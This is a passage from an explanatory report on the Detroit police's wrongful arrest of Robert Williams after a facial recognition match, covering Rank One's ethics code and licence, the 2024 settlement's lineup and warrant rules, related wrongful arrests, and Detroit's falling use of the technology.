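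IPVM, a trade publication on security cameras, tries to test products under conditions closer to real use. According to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions*, IPVM varied the camera's tilt, the light and the angle of approach for its first ranking, in 2023, and included people in groups and people wearing accessories. Accuracy often fell short of the 99% or more that vendors advertised. Mert Karakaya, a research engineer speaking for IPVM, said such claims rest on idealised or simplified tests. He agreed with an earlier government finding that most errors arise when the camera captures the image, before any algorithm compares it with another.

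The ranking did not include Rank One, so its results are not evidence about Rank One's accuracy in particular. The eight vendors ranked were Avigilon, BriefCam, Hikvision, IronYun, Oosto, Rhombus, Turing and Verkada. The results do show how quickly a search can get harder outside the laboratory. Some systems performed well with a short watchlist but struggled with a database of close to 2,500 faces. Michigan's database is about 20,000 times as large.

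## The lawsuit, the 2024 settlement and what changed

When Williams's arrest became public in June 2020, Klare, then Rank One's chief executive, said the company would "add a legal means to revoke any use of our software" that violated its code of ethics, according to ITPro's *Rank One Computing to address misuse of its facial recognition technology*. He also promised a technical review of possible safeguards.

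### Rank One's code and its licence

Rank One Computing published its *Facial Recognition Code of Ethics* in November 2019, after the search that listed Williams but before police arrested him. The code states that face recognition "should not support probable cause for arrest, search or seizure". Police were to use it for violent crimes and felonies, but not for victimless misdemeanours. Prosecutors charged the Shinola theft as a felony, so the code would have allowed the search but not Bussa's use of the result.

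The company has since weakened its rule on arrests. Under the July 2021 version, ROC's *Code of Ethics*, face recognition should not be the "sole support" of probable cause, and police should also have independent evidence. A search result can therefore form part of the case for an arrest. The rule now mentions only US citizens, and the line about misdemeanours is gone. Bussa had Johnston's identification of Williams as well as the search result, so a detective in his position could argue that he had followed the newer wording.

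In 2021 Rank One also wrote that it "will require" customers and partners to follow the code or write their own policy that protects constitutional rights. By June 2025, ROC's *Code of Ethics* (2025) used "challenge" in place of "require".

ROC's *End User License Agreement* (2026) is firmer. Users agree to abide by the code, and they lose the licence if they break a material term and do not fix the breach within ten days. In a business description drawn from its filings, ROC says it added the code to its licences so it could limit a violator's access. It does not say when, and it names no customer that has lost access. Still, ROC had kept the legal part of Klare's promise by February 2026 at the latest.

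It is less certain whether this binds police. A user accepts the licence by clicking a button or using the software, but Michigan's police used Rank One's algorithm inside DataWorks Plus's system, and the licence alone does not show whether they accepted these terms. Only Rank One could enforce them, because the licence gives no rights to third parties, so a man in Williams's position could not sue over a breach. Rank One may inspect a user's records once a year, but to enforce the terms it would have to discover that a detective had misused a lead and be willing to lose a customer.

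The licence also requires users to install updates within 180 days, which would deal with the old version that the Michigan State Police seem to have been running in 2023. It forbids users to publish benchmarks or performance evaluations, so a police force that tested the algorithm on its own surveillance pictures, as NIST advises, could not publish the results.

The technical review has produced fewer visible results. The licence covers products such as ROC Examine and ROC Evidence, but neither the licence nor the code describes a feature that would stop a detective from treating a candidate match as an identification.

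The company publicly disputed the need for bans on face recognition and called for rules. In July 2021 its general counsel, David Ray, argued against bans before a Massachusetts commission, saying that claims of inaccuracy, bias and abuse were "not well supported by the record" (Ray, 2021). By then the record on abuse, at least, included a police chief's public criticism of his own department's work on the Williams case. In September the company joined the Security Industry Association in urging the industry to adopt a code of ethics (Rank One Computing, *Rank One Takes a Stand on Ethical Face Recognition*, 2021).

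### Williams v. City of Detroit

Williams sued the city, its police chief and Bussa in federal court on 13 April 2021. He did not sue Rank One, DataWorks Plus or the State Police, so the case never tested whether a vendor can be liable for a false match.

The main claim against Bussa rested on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires probable cause for an arrest warrant. The ACLU argued that Bussa had none, and that he obtained the warrant by knowingly or recklessly misleading the magistrate about Johnston and the reliability of the search. Williams also sued Bussa for false arrest under Michigan law.

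To hold a US city liable when an employee violates someone's rights, the plaintiff has to trace the violation to the city's policies, customs or failure to train. The ACLU alleged that Detroit had no face recognition policy when its police requested the search, and that it gave new detectives no formal training between at least 2017 and 2020. Officers ticked a box on a computer to confirm that they had read a new policy.

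The remaining claim, under Michigan's Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act, depended much more on the software. The act bars public services from treating people unequally because of race. Williams's lawyers argued that the police did so by using a technology that misidentifies Black people more often. They cited NIST's 2019 results for two Rank One algorithms, which they said misidentified Black people at far higher rates than white people. Those results are more specific than NIST's general finding, but the complaint does not establish that either algorithm was the version the State Police ran.

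At the July 2020 police board meeting, the city's chief lawyer, Lawrence Garcia, said that Craig did not consider the case defensible, "so we would be conceding liability". The county prosecutor, Kym Worthy, apologised for the charge. But in the 2024 settlement, the parties called the agreement a compromise and not "an admission of liability". Such denials are routine in settlements, and Garcia spoke before anyone had sued, about a position the city expected to take. The specific errors that Craig and Graveline admitted at the July 2020 meeting are better evidence of what went wrong than either statement about liability.

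### Detroit's earlier rules and two more arrests

Detroit bought its DataWorks Plus system in 2017 for $1 million, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. The city's first face recognition rules came in April 2019, weeks after the Williams search. They required the Crime Intelligence Unit to check the quality of each picture and have a second examiner review each lead. But the ACLU says detectives outside the unit did not have to know these rules, and the unit did not have to apply them to searches by the State Police. A separate directive for the whole department contained two sentences on face recognition.

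The department adopted a stronger policy on 19 September 2019. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required two levels of review for each lead, and made analysts get a supervisor's approval before sending a picture to the State Police. Craig said in July 2020 that he was "convinced" this policy would have prevented Williams's arrest if it had been in place earlier. James White, then his deputy and later his successor, agreed.

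They were right about the search, since stealing watches from a shop is neither a violent crime nor a home invasion. But the policy had been in force for more than three months when officers arrested Williams. It applied to new searches, and the department did not review old ones or the warrants that resulted from them.

By then Detroit police had arrested another innocent man in the same way. Bussa was investigating an assault and theft that the victim had filmed on a phone. He sent a still to the Crime Intelligence Unit, whose search produced Michael Oliver as a lead, and a witness then picked Oliver from six photos. The ACLU says that the detective who showed the photos knew which man was the suspect, and that Oliver's arms are covered in tattoos while the man in the video had none. Police arrested Oliver on 31 July 2019, the day after Johnston picked Williams, and held him for three days.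 Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Oliver's case became public after Williams's.

The arrest of Porcha Woodruff is a better test of the September policy. BridgeDetroit dates it to February 2023, more than three years after the policy took effect. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, dates it to 2022, also well after the policy began. Six officers arrested Woodruff at home when she was eight months pregnant. She spent 11 hours in detention on charges of robbery and carjacking, and prosecutors dismissed the case a month later. The policy's limit on searches could not protect her because robbery counts as a violent crime.

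Woodruff's arrest shows that Craig and White's policy left the main weakness in place, though it does not disprove what they said about Williams. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)*, police in each of the known Detroit cases put the person the search had found into a photo lineup. The 2019 policy said a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest, but a lineup gave detectives a second basis.

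These cases are evidence about Detroit's police more than about Rank One, because the ACLU's complaint does not name the algorithm used to identify Oliver, and neither BridgeDetroit nor Metro Times names one in Woodruff's case.

If police used the software alone to identify people, Craig once said, "I would say 96 percent of the time it would misidentify." This was an impression. In the remark the ACLU quotes, he cited no searches with known answers and did not say whether he meant the top candidate, the whole list or the examiner's choice. The figure cannot be compared with NIST's miss rates, which measure something else.

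### What Detroit agreed to

The settlement took effect on 28 June 2024, when Judge Laurie Michelson signed the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, a sum missing from the public court file because the parties redacted the payment terms. The rest of the agreement is public and concerns how Detroit police work:

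- **Arrests.** Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a search lead, or of a lead plus a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- **Lineups.** Only someone who saw the suspect in person may take part. A supervisor must first confirm that reliable evidence, apart from the search, points to the suspect. The officer who shows the photos must not know which one is the suspect's, and shows them one at a time.
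- **Disclosure.** The lead report must show the original picture and any changes to it, and list weaknesses such as low light or a partly hidden face. It must also give the date of the matching photo, and the number and dates of other photos of the same person in the database. Detectives must attach the report to any warrant request for that person.
- **Training.** Detectives who use face recognition must learn how a search works, what makes it unreliable, and that studies have found lower accuracy for people with darker skin.
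- **Review of old cases.** The department had 180 days to examine every arrest or warrant that followed a search lead between February 2017 and August 2023. It must tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028, and until then the department may not propose weaker rules.

The settlement omits two measures that Williams sought in his complaint. One was a ban on police use of the technology for as long as its error rates differed materially by race. The other was a requirement that magistrates receive the algorithm's error rates by race and sex. Detroit's detectives do now learn about these racial differences in their training. The ACLU still favours a complete ban.

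### Would the new rules have stopped Williams's arrest?

Most likely they would have, several times over, if officers had followed them. The table applies the current rules to the steps that failed.

| Step that failed | Current Detroit rule | Effect in Williams's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | Violent crimes and first-degree home invasions only, much as in 2019 | No search for a shop theft |
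| Probe image | Analysts reject unsuitable pictures | Uncertain, because the rule sets no minimum size |
| State Police search and choice of Williams | None that binds the State Police | Little or none |
| Match with an expired licence | Report gives the dates of all photos of the person | The missing match with his newer photo would have been visible |
| Lineup | Eyewitnesses only, with prior independent evidence | Johnston could not have taken part |
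| Warrant request | Independent evidence, and approval by two commanders | Bussa had no such evidence to offer |

The rules are strongest on lineups and warrants. Police may no longer use the photo that the search returned in a lineup, but this rule would have made no difference in Williams's case because Bussa used a newer photo. The rules do more to protect a lookalike by requiring police to have another reason to suspect him before they ask a witness to choose.

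Much therefore depends on what counts as independent evidence. The policy's examples include DNA, phone location data and eyewitness testimony, but it sets no minimum strength for the evidence. A detective might offer a vague description that fits thousands of men. The two commanders who must approve the request are supposed to catch that, and are a better check than the timekeeping sergeant who signed Bussa's request. The commanders' judgement is the main protection for crimes like the robbery in Woodruff's case, where police may still run a search.

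The agreement changes much less about the search itself. It sets no minimum similarity score, and the lead report records how many photos a search returned but not the score or rank of the person chosen. A detective who received Williams's name today would still not learn that eight other photos had scored higher. Detroit can also still send pictures to the State Police, who are not a party to the settlement and can choose their own algorithms, settings and standards for pictures.

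### Fewer searches, and an unpublished review

Detroit police now use face recognition very little. In 2020, detectives submitted 115 search requests. By BridgeDetroit's account, published in spring 2026, the department used the technology 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025. The department called the 2025 figure a 91% drop from 2023, which implies about 100 uses that year. (The 2020 figure counts requests, so it may include some that analysts turned down.)

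The department credits the stricter rules for the large fall in 2024 and 2025. The timing fits, and the 2019 policy had produced no comparable fall. But the settlement took effect halfway through 2024, and BridgeDetroit dates the department's policy changes to that August. Without monthly figures, nobody can tell how much of the fall came before then, perhaps because of Woodruff's arrest or the publicity around the lawsuits.

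The share of searches that yield a lead has also dropped, from 60% of requests in 2020 to one of the nine searches in 2025. Examiners may have become more willing to report that they found nobody, but nine searches are too few to be sure. Neither figure measures accuracy. All nine searches were for Black men.

BridgeDetroit lists no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's, but so few searches say little about whether the rules work. Suppose the department ran about 100 searches in each year from 2020 to 2023, and that they led to one wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would be expected to produce

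37 × 1/400 ≈ 0.09

wrongful arrests even under the old rules. There may also be cases that never became public. The fall in searches has itself reduced the risk, whatever the other rules add.

The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the review of old cases, but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings. It also said it had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. That is hard to reconcile with the settlement, which required auditors to identify every arrest that followed a search lead over six years. A count of the arrests made without independent evidence would show whether the Williams, Oliver and Woodruff cases were rare or just the ones that became public.

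Detroit says it has spent nothing on face recognition since 2022, after paying about $2.4 million in all. It says its reports to the police board include the searches that the State Police run for it. BridgeDetroit tried to check by asking the State Police how many searches Detroit had requested since 2020. The State Police quoted $1,000 for the records. The outlet narrowed its request and was still waiting for an answer when it published. The settlement's rules on lineups and warrants do not apply to the other Michigan police forces that use the same service.
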